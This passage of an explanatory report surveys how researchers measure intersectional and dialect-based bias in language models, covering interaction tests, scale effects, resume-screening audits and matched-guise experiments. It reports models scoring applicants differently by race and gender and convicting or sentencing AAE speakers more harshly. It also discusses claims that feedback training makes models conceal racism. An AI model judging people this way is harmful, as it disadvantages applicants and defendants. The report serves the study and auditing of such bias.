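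Rahul and colleagues instead keep each person's predicted ratings and randomly decide, person by person, whether to flip the sign of the remainder. This preserves the separate effects but removes any interaction, because about half of the remainders that the interaction had pushed one way now point the other way and cancel the rest. They create 2,000 such datasets and repeat the whole calculation on each.

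With 738 tests at the usual 5% level, about 37 pairs would look significant even if no interactions existed. Distances for pairs that few people share also vary more by chance, so the researchers first convert every distance to the number of standard deviations it lies above its average. They then record only the largest value among all 738 pairs in each artificial dataset. A pair in the real data counts as significant if its value exceeds 95% of these maxima. The chance of even one false alarm across all the tests should then be about 5%.

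### How well the tests work

Nobody knows which interactions a real model contains, so researchers can't use its answers to check whether a test is right. Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets from the answers of three models, keeping the separate effects and removing the interactions, so any flag in these datasets is false. The single-attribute criterion, with its chance level set by shuffling labels, raised at least one false flag in every dataset and an average of 66.1 per dataset, compared with an average of 0.09 for ADDIS.

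They then planted interactions of known size. They gave the single-attribute criterion the same sign-flipping procedure as ADDIS, which almost eliminated the criterion's false flags, but it recovered only 32% of the planted interactions, while ADDIS recovered 84%. The criterion misses interactions because it measures distance from the average person instead of from the sum. When they planted a fairly small interaction in line with a pair's existing shift, the criterion found it 43% of the time and ADDIS 38%. When they planted one of the same size at a right angle to the shift, the criterion never found it and ADDIS found it 53% of the time.

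The 84% probably overstates ADDIS's performance, because the planted pattern copied interactions that ADDIS had detected in real answers, as the researchers acknowledge. The test does less well when an interaction affects a single questionnaire item. It found 53% of those interactions, while ordinary regressions run separately on each item found 97% or more but also raised many more false flags.

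A more serious weakness appears when answers are whole numbers. Suppose a person's underlying score on an item is 2.2, the model answers 3 if the score is above 2.5, and each of two attributes adds 0.2. Either attribute alone raises the score to 2.4, so the answer stays at 2, but both together raise it to 2.6, so the answer becomes 3. The answers therefore contain an interaction that the underlying scores do not. ADDIS raised at least one false flag in 20% of datasets rounded this way, four times its target. That figure leaves out flags on pairs where rounding alone creates a detectable interaction. If every flag counts as false, as a literal reading of the study's preregistered plan requires, the rate is 40%.

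The models' real answers are also all whole numbers, so any single flag should be judged by the weaker error control. When the researchers kept the rounded noise but forced the average answers back to an exact sum, false flags fell to 4.7%, which suggests that the test itself is working. ADDIS was detecting real departures from addition in the answers, but these are weak evidence of how the model treats the people described.

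Other methods test for departures from addition. The most familiar is a regression with an extra term for each combination, whose coefficient estimates the interaction. Another is MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy), developed to study health inequalities. It treats every full combination of attributes as a group. Evans and colleagues demonstrate it on simulated data for 33,000 people in 384 groups, formed from two sexes, three racial categories and four levels each of education, income and age.

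A MAIHDA analysis fits two models, as *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement* (2022) explains. The first estimates how much of the total variation lies between groups rather than within them. The second adds the separate effect of each attribute, so any remaining differences between groups reflect interactions. The method pulls each group's estimate towards the overall pattern, more strongly when the group is small, so a group of eight people with an extreme average doesn't produce an extreme estimate. *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (2024) reports that supporters value this accuracy for small groups and find the method easier to manage as the number of attribute combinations grows. However, *Understanding unequal ageing* reports that researchers dispute what the remaining group differences mean.

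The table compares the methods on Rahul and colleagues' datasets. The first two columns of figures give the share of datasets with at least one false flag when the researchers had planted nothing. The last two cover rounded answers with large planted interactions, and show how many of those interactions each method found and how many of its flags were correct.

| Method | False flags, unrounded scale scores | False flags, rounded answers | Planted interactions found | Flags that were correct |
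|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDIS | 8.7% | 20.0% | 78% | 72% |
| Regression, ordinary errors | 36.0% | 100% | 86% | 20% |
| Regression, robust errors | 9.3% | 99.3% | 59% | 20% |
| MAIHDA | not tested | 96.7% | 76% | 28% |

"Robust" errors allow the amount of noise to differ between groups. With them, a conventional regression controls false flags on unrounded answers about as well as ADDIS, so an auditor whose outcome is continuous may not need the newer method. On rounded answers, however, the regressions and MAIHDA raised false flags in nearly every dataset. The result for MAIHDA comes from only 30 datasets. It also measures how well MAIHDA detects individual combinations, whereas Evans and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to describe how much inequality lies between groups.

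The choice of criterion considerably changes the results on real answers. Across 13 open models, ADDIS flagged an average of 3.0% of the pairs and the single-attribute criterion flagged 7.1%, with little overlap between the two.

### The same data can interact on one scale and not on another

Rounding is one example of a wider difficulty. Whether two effects "add" depends on the units, and there is often more than one reasonable choice. Take a model that flags 10% of applicants for extra checks. The odds of a flag are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Suppose each of two attributes doubles the odds. With one attribute they are 2 to 9, which is a rate of 18.2%. With both they are 4 to 9, or 30.8%. The additive prediction in percentage points is only

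10 + 8.2 + 8.2 = 26.4%

The interaction is 4.4 percentage points in probability, but the odds ratios show no interaction, since each attribute doubles the odds whether or not the other is present.

This matters because models differ greatly in how lenient they are, as the hiring tests of Gao and colleagues showed. For example, two models might both halve the odds of acceptance for each of two attributes, but one might accept 90% of applicants with neither attribute and the other only 10%.

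| | Lenient model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attribute | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| One attribute | 81.8% | 5.3% |
| Both attributes | 69.2% | 2.7% |
| Additive prediction for both | 73.6% | 0.5% |
| Interaction | −4.4 points | +2.2 points |

The lenient model seems to penalise the combination of attributes by more than the sum of the separate penalties, and the strict model by less, although both respond to the attributes in the same way. After the first penalty, the strict model accepts so few people that the second can't lower its acceptance rate by as many points.

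VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two attributes both have an effect, they must interact on some scale, because effects that add exactly as differences can't also multiply exactly as ratios. Saying that two attributes interact therefore tells readers very little unless the scale is given. In their lung cancer example, the risk was 0.11% for non-smokers who had not worked with asbestos, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos and 4.50% for people with both risks. The combined risk is 3.0 percentage points above what adding the two separate increases to the baseline would give, but 22% below what multiplying the separate risk ratios would give.

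They recommend looking at both scales, but argue that differences in percentage points matter more for practical decisions because they translate into numbers of people. If a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 10% in another, the ratio is 2.5 in both, but a hundred doses cure three more people in the first group and six more in the second. Similarly, percentage points show how many interviews job applicants lose. Odds are more useful for studying how a model treats attributes internally, or for comparing a lenient model with a strict one. Publishing all four rates lets readers make either comparison.

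The choice of scale can affect even a study designed to separate additive effects from interactions. Kanubala and Valera define interactions in terms of probabilities, but they generated their loan decisions by adding the effects of race and gender inside a curved function, much as odds work in the example above. So their datasets with "only additive" bias will generally contain some interaction by their own definition.

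If an attribute helps people in one group and hurts them in another, the interaction remains under any change of scale that keeps the rates in the same order. Kline and colleagues, for example, estimated that a female name helped white applicants and hurt Black ones. If the attribute helps both groups or hurts both, but by different amounts, the interaction is weaker evidence of intersectional bias, particularly when the rates are close to 0% or 100%.

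### Why interactions need so much data

An interaction is harder to measure than a gap for a single attribute. In a balanced design, the overall gender gap is the average of two gaps, one among white applicants and one among Black applicants. The interaction is the difference between them. Averaging two equally noisy numbers reduces the noise, and subtracting one from the other increases it. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives the formulas. With N cases spread evenly over the four combinations, and outcomes with a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors are

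overall gap: 2σ / √N

interaction: 4σ / √N

With 10,000 separate decisions and an acceptance rate near 50%, the standard error would be 1 percentage point for the gender gap and 2 points for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the gap would take four times as many decisions.

Four times the data is enough only if the interaction is as large as the gap. Gelman considers an interaction half as large more realistic, and detecting that requires 16 times the data. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the gap then has a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If it does find a significant interaction, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large, because only an exaggerated estimate could reach significance. Each further halving of the interaction quadruples the data needed. For one set of clinical trials, *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial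 randomised controlled trials* gives sample sizes of 664, 2,656 and 10,624 as the interaction shrinks by half each time.

These multiples depend on what the researcher compares the interaction with. The gender gap among white applicants alone is estimated from only half the data, so the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times as large as that gap's, rather than twice, and matching its precision takes double the data.

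Showing a model all four versions of each application reduces both standard errors, as pairing does for a single gap, but the interaction's standard error is still twice the overall gap's.

Small groups were also an obstacle in one of the court cases Crenshaw discusses. A Black woman who sued Hughes Helicopters had statistics showing that the company promoted men more than women. The court did not accept her as a representative of all women or all Black employees, so she had to prove her case with figures for Black women alone. According to Crenshaw, there were too few Black women for her to show discrimination statistically, even if she had proved that qualified candidates existed.

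The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five attributes with four values each make 4⁵ = 1,024 profiles. The simplest way to use fewer is to start from one profile and change one attribute at a time, but this design can't detect interactions because it never combines two changes. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of how measured bias varies with the prompt, acknowledges this limit in its main experiment and tests interactions separately in a complete grid of 24 combinations.

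A cleverer shortcut is to choose profiles so that every pair of values appears at least once. The 1,024 profiles contain 160 such pairs. Each profile covers ten of them, so 16 well-chosen profiles can cover them all. This looks like a test of every pairwise combination, but it isn't one. A smaller case shows why. With race, gender and age, each with two values, four profiles cover all the pairs. Suppose a model takes 10 points off Black women and otherwise ignores all three attributes:

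| Profile | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Young white man | 60% |
| Older white woman | 60% |
| Older Black man | 60% |
| Young Black woman | 50% |

These results perfectly fit a purely additive account in which the model takes 5 points off Black applicants, takes 5 points off women and gives 5 points to older people. All three effects are false, and the account omits the one real effect. The design includes no older Black women or young Black men, so the data cannot rule out the additive account.

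The same thing happens with 16 profiles and five attributes. An additive account has one starting rate and three differences for each attribute, which makes 16 numbers, so it can always fit 16 average results exactly. Interactions between pairs of attributes add another 90 numbers. Estimating all 106 numbers takes at least 106 profiles, and more to check the fit.

With a language model, testing even the full grid is feasible. Pairing each of 100 applications with all 1,024 profiles takes 102,400 requests, about a tenth of the number of summaries that Nghiem and colleagues collected, though the evidence would still come from only 100 applications.

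Rahul and colleagues could not include every combination of their six attributes, because there are 13,680 combinations and only 10,000 people in their dataset. Instead, they assigned most attributes at random and independently, which gave nearly every pair of values enough people for a test. A third attribute may still account for part of a flagged pair's result. For pairs that too few people shared, the researchers presented the same person in four versions that differed only in the two labels. They found an interaction between caste and class that the broader search had missed.

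## Which effects appear only for particular combinations

Many researchers report intersectional bias, but few publish the average outcome for each of the four combinations of two attributes. Readers need those averages to check the bias against the additive prediction. The fullest published case concerns race and gender in GPT-3.5. The two attributes did interact, but the interaction favoured Black women and left Black men with the lowest scores.

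### Black men and Black women in GPT-3.5

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024; a different team from Haozhe An's) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They drew each invented applicant's work history, education and skills at random from 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They then gave each résumé a name typical of a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man, with equal numbers in each group. The prompt included the job title and almost nothing else about the position.

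Each résumé appears under only one name, so the test is unpaired. Random assignment of names to résumés makes the groups comparable, and the large sample makes up for the precision that pairing would have added.

The table gives each group's result relative to White men. The last column shows the result if an employer hires everyone who scores at least 80, which is about 35% of applicants.

| | Average score | Chance of being hired |
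|---|---|---|
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |
| Black women, additive prediction | −0.080 | 0.0 points |
| Black women, observed | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| Interaction | +0.459 | +1.7 points |

Black women scored above every other group, although they would have scored slightly below White men if the effects of race and gender added up. In the hiring column, the two separate effects cancel exactly, so Black women's entire 1.7-point advantage over White men comes from the interaction between race and gender.

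A female name raised GPT-3.5's score by 0.223 points among White applicants and by 0.682 among Black applicants. A Black name lowered the score by 0.303 among men and raised it by 0.156 among women. The last two effects average −0.074, which is the overall race gap that An and colleagues report. That gap isn't significant at the 5% level, so an auditor who varied only race would have found little difference. Comparing White men with everyone else would have suggested that GPT-3.5 slightly favours minorities, by 0.099 points, even though it scored Black men lowest.

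Chance is a poor explanation for the interaction. An and colleagues test each group against White men and don't test the interaction itself, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its standard error. They report the overall race gap as significant only at the 10% level, which puts it between 1.64 and 1.96 standard errors from zero, so its standard error is about 0.04. By Gelman's formulas, the interaction's standard error is twice that, which puts the interaction of 0.459 five or six standard errors from zero. The estimate is rough because An and colleagues also adjusted their standard errors for differences between jobs.

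Rounding can also create interactions, and GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, but rounding probably does not explain this one. If a Black name had lowered an applicant's underlying score by the same amount for men and women, rounding could have changed the size of that penalty but could not have turned it into an advantage for women. This argument is good but not conclusive, because the advantage of 0.156 points is between two and three standard errors from zero by the same rough estimate.

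The interaction was +1.7 percentage points in GPT-3.5 but −1.4 in callbacks from the large employers that Kline and colleagues tested, so the model did not reproduce those employers' pattern.

*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the team's own summary, attributes the result to stereotypes specifically about Black men. The four averages are equally consistent with that explanation and with a special preference for Black women.

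An and colleagues found the same pattern when they added a real job advertisement to the prompt, with or without a statement that the employer offers equal opportunity. Black men also scored lower both in jobs that employ many Black workers and in jobs that employ few. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 random samples, each containing a fifth of the data, the advantage of Black women over White men exceeded 0.20 points in more than 99% of them. A handful of odd résumés therefore can't explain the result, but all the samples came from the same model and the same basic prompt.

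An and colleagues also compared applicants by state. Women's advantage was larger for applicants from California and New York, and Black men's disadvantage was larger for those from Florida, Georgia and Texas. They say the pattern may be a response to state politics, but they call this only suggestive. Other differences between the five states could also explain it.

Changing the question may matter more than any of these checks. GPT-3.5 favoured men in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test, but it favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score. If the average gender gap can change direction between two such tests of one model family, the interaction may change too.

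### Whether later models do the same

For the version published in PNAS Nexus in 2025, An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They put the resulting differences in hiring probability at about 1 to 3 percentage points. All five models scored women higher than men. The VoxDev article first says that "most" of the models scored Black men below White men, but then describes the pattern as the same in all five. It gives scores only for GPT-3.5.

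Even the stronger claim would not establish an interaction in the other four models. Suppose a model scores White women 2 points higher than White men, Black women 1 point higher than White men, and Black men 1 point lower than White men. This model fits the claim because it favours women and penalises Black men, but the score for Black women is exactly the sum of the race and gender effects. Testing whether the combination matters in GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet requires each model's score for Black women. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that women's advantage carried over to the other four models, which include models from three other developers, and that Black men's disadvantage carried over to most or all of them.

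These results are also hard to compare with those of Gao and colleagues, who found an average preference for Black names in several models from the same year. A model could show that average preference and still penalize Black men if Black women gained more than Black men lost. Keita and colleagues found a gender gap within every racial group they tested, so some gender gaps don't depend on race in this way.

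### Résumés sorted by similarity

Black men also fared worst in a different kind of system. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with related content get similar lists. To screen applicants, a program makes one list for the job description and one for each résumé, then keeps the résumés whose lists point most nearly in the same direction as the job's. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b:

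cos θ = (a·b) / (|a||b|)

It equals 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A chat model's developer may have trained it to answer questions about candidates carefully, but an embedding model gives no answers for a human rater to mark down. Wilson and Caliskan's three models are all built on Mistral 7B, and their developers trained them further to place matching texts close together and unrelated texts far apart. This training rewards a model for finding the right document, and a name is part of the document. One of the three, GritLM, can also generate text, but the researchers used it only to compare documents.

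A name can affect who makes the shortlist even if it changes a résumé's cosine similarity to the job description only slightly. On average, that similarity was only 0.0437 higher for résumés from the same occupation as the job description than for résumés from other occupations. The differences that decide between applicants in the right field are smaller than that.

Wilson and Caliskan used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They placed one of 120 first names at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams, which Black and White Americans bear in nearly equal numbers. In each test, they checked whether the résumés closest to the job description were spread evenly between two groups. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests. Black men did worst, with the models preferring other groups in up to 100% of cases. The trade publication HR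 Dive reports that the models never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

The gender preference appears to change direction with race. The models rarely preferred women's names overall. Among Black names, however, they preferred women to men, while the difference between White men and White women was much smaller. A large advantage for Black women over Black men should shift the overall result towards women, but it may not if few Black names reach the shortlist when all four groups compete. The overall comparison would then mostly reflect how White men fare against White women.

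The interaction therefore seems to run in the same direction as in GPT-3.5, with a female name helping Black applicants more than White ones. Its size can't be calculated from the headline percentages, because the additive formula requires the share of each group's résumés that the model selected. The headline percentages count tests, so a group that loses every test gets the same 100% whether it loses narrowly or by a wide margin.

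Part of the apparent racial preference may be a preference for familiar names. In one set, the researchers chose White names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to mirror the US population. Matching the names' frequency differently could change whether White or Black names were favored in most tests. Familiarity is a weaker explanation for the gap between Black men and Black women, because their names were about equally common. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, could raise the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%.

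### Gender with orientation, and caste with class

Outside hiring, Rahul and colleagues ran the broadest search for interactions, using invented people in India. Across 13 open models, their test flagged an average of about 22 of the 738 pairs per model, and the single-attribute criterion used in conventional audits flagged about 52, but only about nine pairs were on both lists. So most of the pairs that a conventional audit would have labelled intersectional could not be distinguished from two ordinary biases added together, and the same audit would have missed more than half of the pairs that the stricter test found.

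In every model, the strongest interaction was between gender identity and sexual orientation. One reason may be linguistic, since what an orientation implies about someone's life depends on that person's gender, but Rahul and colleagues did not test this.

The interaction between gender identity and orientation appeared again in all 13 models when the researchers presented each person in four versions that differed only in the two labels. The interaction between caste and class, which only this method could detect, appeared in 12 of the 13. Rounding is still a problem with this method because the models answered in whole numbers.

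These findings concern what models attribute to people, not decisions about them. For example, a model might rate a poor member of one caste as more anxious than the separate effects of caste and poverty predict, without denying that person anything. The test also ignores the direction of an interaction, so the model may describe a flagged pair unusually favorably.

Whether a combination raised or lowered the ratings also depended on how the prompt was worded, although the same pairings stood out when Rahul and colleagues reworded the prompt or drew a new sample of people. The results show that these models treat caste and class as connected, but not that they consistently rate poor people from a particular caste higher or lower. The researchers therefore present the flagged pairs as candidates for closer study. The natural next step would be to give a model the same people, each described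 in four versions, and have it make a decision such as who gets a loan.

### When the job reverses the gap

A gender gap can also depend on the job. This isn't intersectional bias in the usual sense, because occupation isn't an attribute like race or caste, but an average can hide it in the same way.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026. The study was part of a project at Bocconi University in Milan. Elass (2024) registered the design in advance in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, which limits how freely the researchers could choose their analyses afterwards. They had six models write résumés for men and women in 98 US occupations, then had models score the résumés and suggest pay. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the models wrote 35,280 résumés, 60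 for each combination of model and occupation.

Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, gives the fullest account of how the gap in scores between women and men varied by occupation. The average gap was close to zero, but women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. In a simulated first round of selection, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to get through.

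The bias entered both when the models wrote résumés and when they scored them. When writing for women, the models more often stressed friendliness and a willingness to help colleagues or take on extra duties. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a separate program could still tell in 81% of cases, from the wording, whether a model had written a résumé for a man or a woman. The models then scored the same document differently when the stated gender changed, so an applicant could lose a little at each stage.

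Gender differences in recommended pay did not cancel out across occupations as the differences in scores did. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended on average 1.6% less for women, about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide, the difference reached about $186. When only the applicant's name signalled gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 recommended more.

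Instructions did not correct the bias well. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed little, and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, many times the original gap. More detail about the applicant's education and experience made the written résumés less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in scoring.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this explains why earlier studies of gender contradict one another. It probably explains some of the conflict, because a study's result will depend on which jobs it includes, but it can't explain all of it. The JobFair test found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o biased against men in healthcare and also in construction, which employs very few women. An and colleagues likewise found that women scored higher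 both in jobs with an above-median share of women and in those with a below-median share. However, they used only 20 jobs, and splitting them at the median would group strongly male jobs with nearly balanced ones.

Other studies do find the reversal. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) made more than 14,000 résumés for the Mexican labour market and switched only the name and stated gender. The model scored the same résumé higher as a man's for jobs such as truck driver, and higher as a woman's for nursing and primary teaching. Chief financial officer was an exception among top jobs because the model favoured women for it, so its preferences didn't simply follow each occupation's pay or prestige.

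Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave several open models 332,044 real job advertisements from India and asked each model whether an equally qualified man or woman should get the interview. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, and women got fewer callbacks in male-dominated occupations than in those associated with women. Equal treatment would give women 50% of callbacks, but their share ranged from 1.4% in one model to 87.3% in another, so an employer's choice of model could matter more than the occupation. A model that almost always picks the woman may still pick her slightly less often for an engineering job, but an auditor who looked only at engineering would see a strong preference for women.

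The effect of race may also depend on the job. In *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), GPT gave women lower scores for occupations in which most workers are men, and gave people of colour lower scores than White people in fields where White workers are more dominant. When GPT wrote résumés from names alone, it placed Asian men in computing and Black and Hispanic women in service jobs. These look like stereotypes about combinations of race and gender, though separate tendencies to give service jobs to women and to Black and Hispanic people could produce the same pattern. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the rate at which GPT assigned each occupation to all the other groups.

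### Systems that can't tell candidates apart

A small gap for every combination is reassuring only if the system is judging the candidates. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, ran two experiments on eight widely used AI platforms. The first compared invented résumés that were matched except for signs of race and gender. Some platforms penalised candidates whose résumés carried any such sign, and others favoured different combinations for different jobs. The second tested whether the platforms could assess candidates, using résumés that didn't suit the job and résumés with manipulated keywords. Several platforms that had looked relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

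A program that gives every applicant 70 out of 100 shows no race gap, no gender gap and no interaction between the two, but it is useless for choosing between applicants. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". The pretrained models that Wang and colleagues tested may be a milder case. Webster therefore proposes that auditors test for competence as well as bias before anyone relies on a system. A platform can fail both tests, for example if its scores change with an applicant's name but not with their experience.

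Reporting a gap as Cohen's d can also exaggerate it in audits that use closely matched résumés, because nearly identical résumés get nearly identical scores, which makes the standard deviation small. Suppose two groups differ by half a point on a 100-point scale. If one résumé is scored many times and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, then d is 2, which is very large by the usual convention. Among real applicants, whose scores might have a standard deviation of 10, the same half-point difference gives a d of 0.05. An interaction reported only as a standardised effect can be inflated in the same way, so readers need the difference in points and, if there is a cut-off, the number of applicants that the difference moves across it.

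## Covert bias and the dialect experiments

A person's dialect can trigger covert bias even when the text never mentions race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models short texts in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed dialect that many African Americans speak, and in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that schools treat as the norm. They then compared the models' judgements of the writers. GPT-4's strongest associations included "brilliant" and "intelligent" when a prompt named Black people, but "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant" when the prompt contained only a text in AAE.

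### What "covert" means

The word "covert" refers to the indirect cue and to the contrast with a model's answers when the text names the group, not to an intention. To show deliberate concealment, researchers would need evidence that a model represents its own bias and answers so as to mislead people about it. None of the experiments in this section tested for that, but some descriptions of them suggest intent. Gupta's *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* opens with "ChatGPT is a closet racist." In their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues wrote that feedback training "teaches language models to conceal their racism". In the Nature version they wrote that it "obscures the racism on the surface", which is closer to what they measured.

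Covert bias is also different from implicit bias in people. Psychologists measure implicit bias with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. Many people who sincerely support equality are faster when negative words share a category with a marginalised group. Psychologists regard such associations as less intentional and harder to control than stated opinions. A language model gives no comparable reaction times. Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted the test for models in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They warn against comparing models' scores with people's and say that an indirect measure implies nothing about conscious or unconscious states. They had called their measure "LLM Implicit Bias" in the 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*,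 and renamed it the "LLM Word Association Test" for publication.

### From recorded voices to word probabilities

The dialect experiments adapt the matched guise technique, which the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced in 1960 to study attitudes to language. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. In the stricter form, one person records both versions, so differences between speakers can't explain a difference in the judgements. Researchers who used the technique with AAE found that listeners identify its speakers as Black more often than chance would predict, and attach racial stereotypes to them. In one experiment that Hofmann and colleagues describe, people heard a Black speaker give an alibi and judged him more criminal and less trustworthy when he gave it in AAE.

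Matched guise probing replaces the voices with written texts and the listeners with a model. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in AAE and an SAE translation of each. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". In AAE grammar, this "be" marks something that happens regularly. The researchers put each text into nine prompts, such as "A person who says [text] tends to be", and recorded the probability the model gave each of 37 adjectives as the next word.

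The score for an adjective compares its probability after the two versions of each text. Write pₐ for the probability after the AAE version and pₛ for the probability after the SAE version. With n pairs of texts, the score is

q = (1/n) × Σ log(pₐ / pₛ)

A positive score means that the model links the word more strongly with AAE, and a negative score means that it links the word more strongly with SAE. Here are invented probabilities for the word "lazy" in three pairs:

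| Pair | After AAE text | After SAE text | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The three logs average 0.135. Reversing the logarithm gives about 1.14, so switching to AAE typically makes "lazy" 14% more probable. With logs, a doubling in one pair and a halving in another cancel out, as in pairs 1 and 3.

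The score doesn't depend on how common a word is. If a model gave "lazy" ten times the probability after every text, the ratios would stay the same. The score can therefore be used to compare common words with rare ones, but it doesn't show how likely the model is to use a word. A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% scores the same as a rise from 10% to 20%. A high score for "lazy" therefore doesn't mean that the model would be likely to use the word if a user asked about the writer.

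Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All are now old; the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 come from 2019 and 2020, before developers trained models to hold conversations. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained on human feedback.

### Adjectives from 1933

To compare the models with people, Hofmann and colleagues used the Princeton Trilogy (three studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969) and a 2012 follow-up. Participants were given a list of adjectives and picked the five they thought best described an ethnic group. For African Americans, the top five in 1933 were "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid". By 2012 they were "loud", "loyal", "musical", "religious" and "aggressive".

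GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked AAE most strongly with the same five words: "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". For GPT-3.5, the words were "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious". The table shows how highly each model ranked the adjectives that people had chosen in each year. A perfect match scores 1, and random rankings average 0.16. The table omits GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not reveal enough of the model's probabilities.

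| Model | 1933 | 1951 | 1969 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| T5 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Every model agreed most with the stereotypes of 1933, and none agreed with those of 2012 significantly more than chance. When the prompts named Black people instead, the pattern was roughly reversed, and the models' answers overall were closest to the stereotypes of 2012.

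Hofmann and colleagues also conclude that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. They base this on other people's ratings of how favourable the top five adjectives are. But the Princeton participants answered an open question about a named group, while the models never saw the group's name. People might have chosen harsher words if they had judged the same tweets instead of filling in a questionnaire about African Americans. The models' scores also pick out words that separate AAE from SAE, whereas a participant could choose "religious" while thinking it true of most Americans. The models' associations are plainly hostile, but to rank them against human prejudice, researchers would have to give people the same texts.

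### Jobs and verdicts

The second set of experiments replaced the adjectives with decisions. Hofmann and colleagues first measured how strongly the models linked each of 84 occupations with the two dialects. The average score was −0.046, so a text in AAE made a typical occupation about 4% less probable than a text in SAE did. The models linked jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist with SAE, and jobs such as cook, soldier and guard with AAE.

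Hofmann and colleagues then compared the scores with survey ratings of each job's prestige on a scale from 1 to 9. An increase of 1 in the score went with a fall of 7.8 points in prestige. The scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.05, so a typical difference between two jobs corresponds to about 0.4 points of prestige. When each model is analysed separately, the relationship is significant for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, but not for GPT-3.5, where the slope is only −0.9. GPT-3.5 linked AAE strongly with jobs in music and entertainment, some of which have high prestige. The researchers couldn't run this analysis on GPT-4, so the evidence that dialect lowers the prestige of the jobs a model suggests comes entirely from models without feedback training.

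The experiments on criminal judgement did include both newer models. In one, the model was told that a person was accused of an unspecified crime, given a tweet as the person's statement, and asked to choose between "acquitted" and "convicted". In the other, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the model chose between "life" and "death". The tweets were unrelated to any crime, so the model had no real evidence to judge.

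Across all the judgements, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used AAE and 62.1% of those who used SAE, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. They sentenced 27.7% of AAE users and 22.8% of SAE users to death, a gap of 4.9 points. The table lists the AAE rate, the SAE rate and the gap in percentage points. T5's vocabulary lacks the words needed for the first experiment.

| Model | Convicted, AAE / SAE | Gap | Death sentence, AAE / SAE | Gap |
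|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% / 63.6% | 3.7 | 39.4% / 29.2% | 10.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% / 60.9% | 11.8 | 33.4% / 30.0% | 3.4 |
| T5 | no result | | 13.1% / 13.0% | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% / 34.5% | 18.0 | 41.0% / 30.2% | 10.8 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% / 35.3% | 14.5 | 10.5% / 6.2% | 4.3 |

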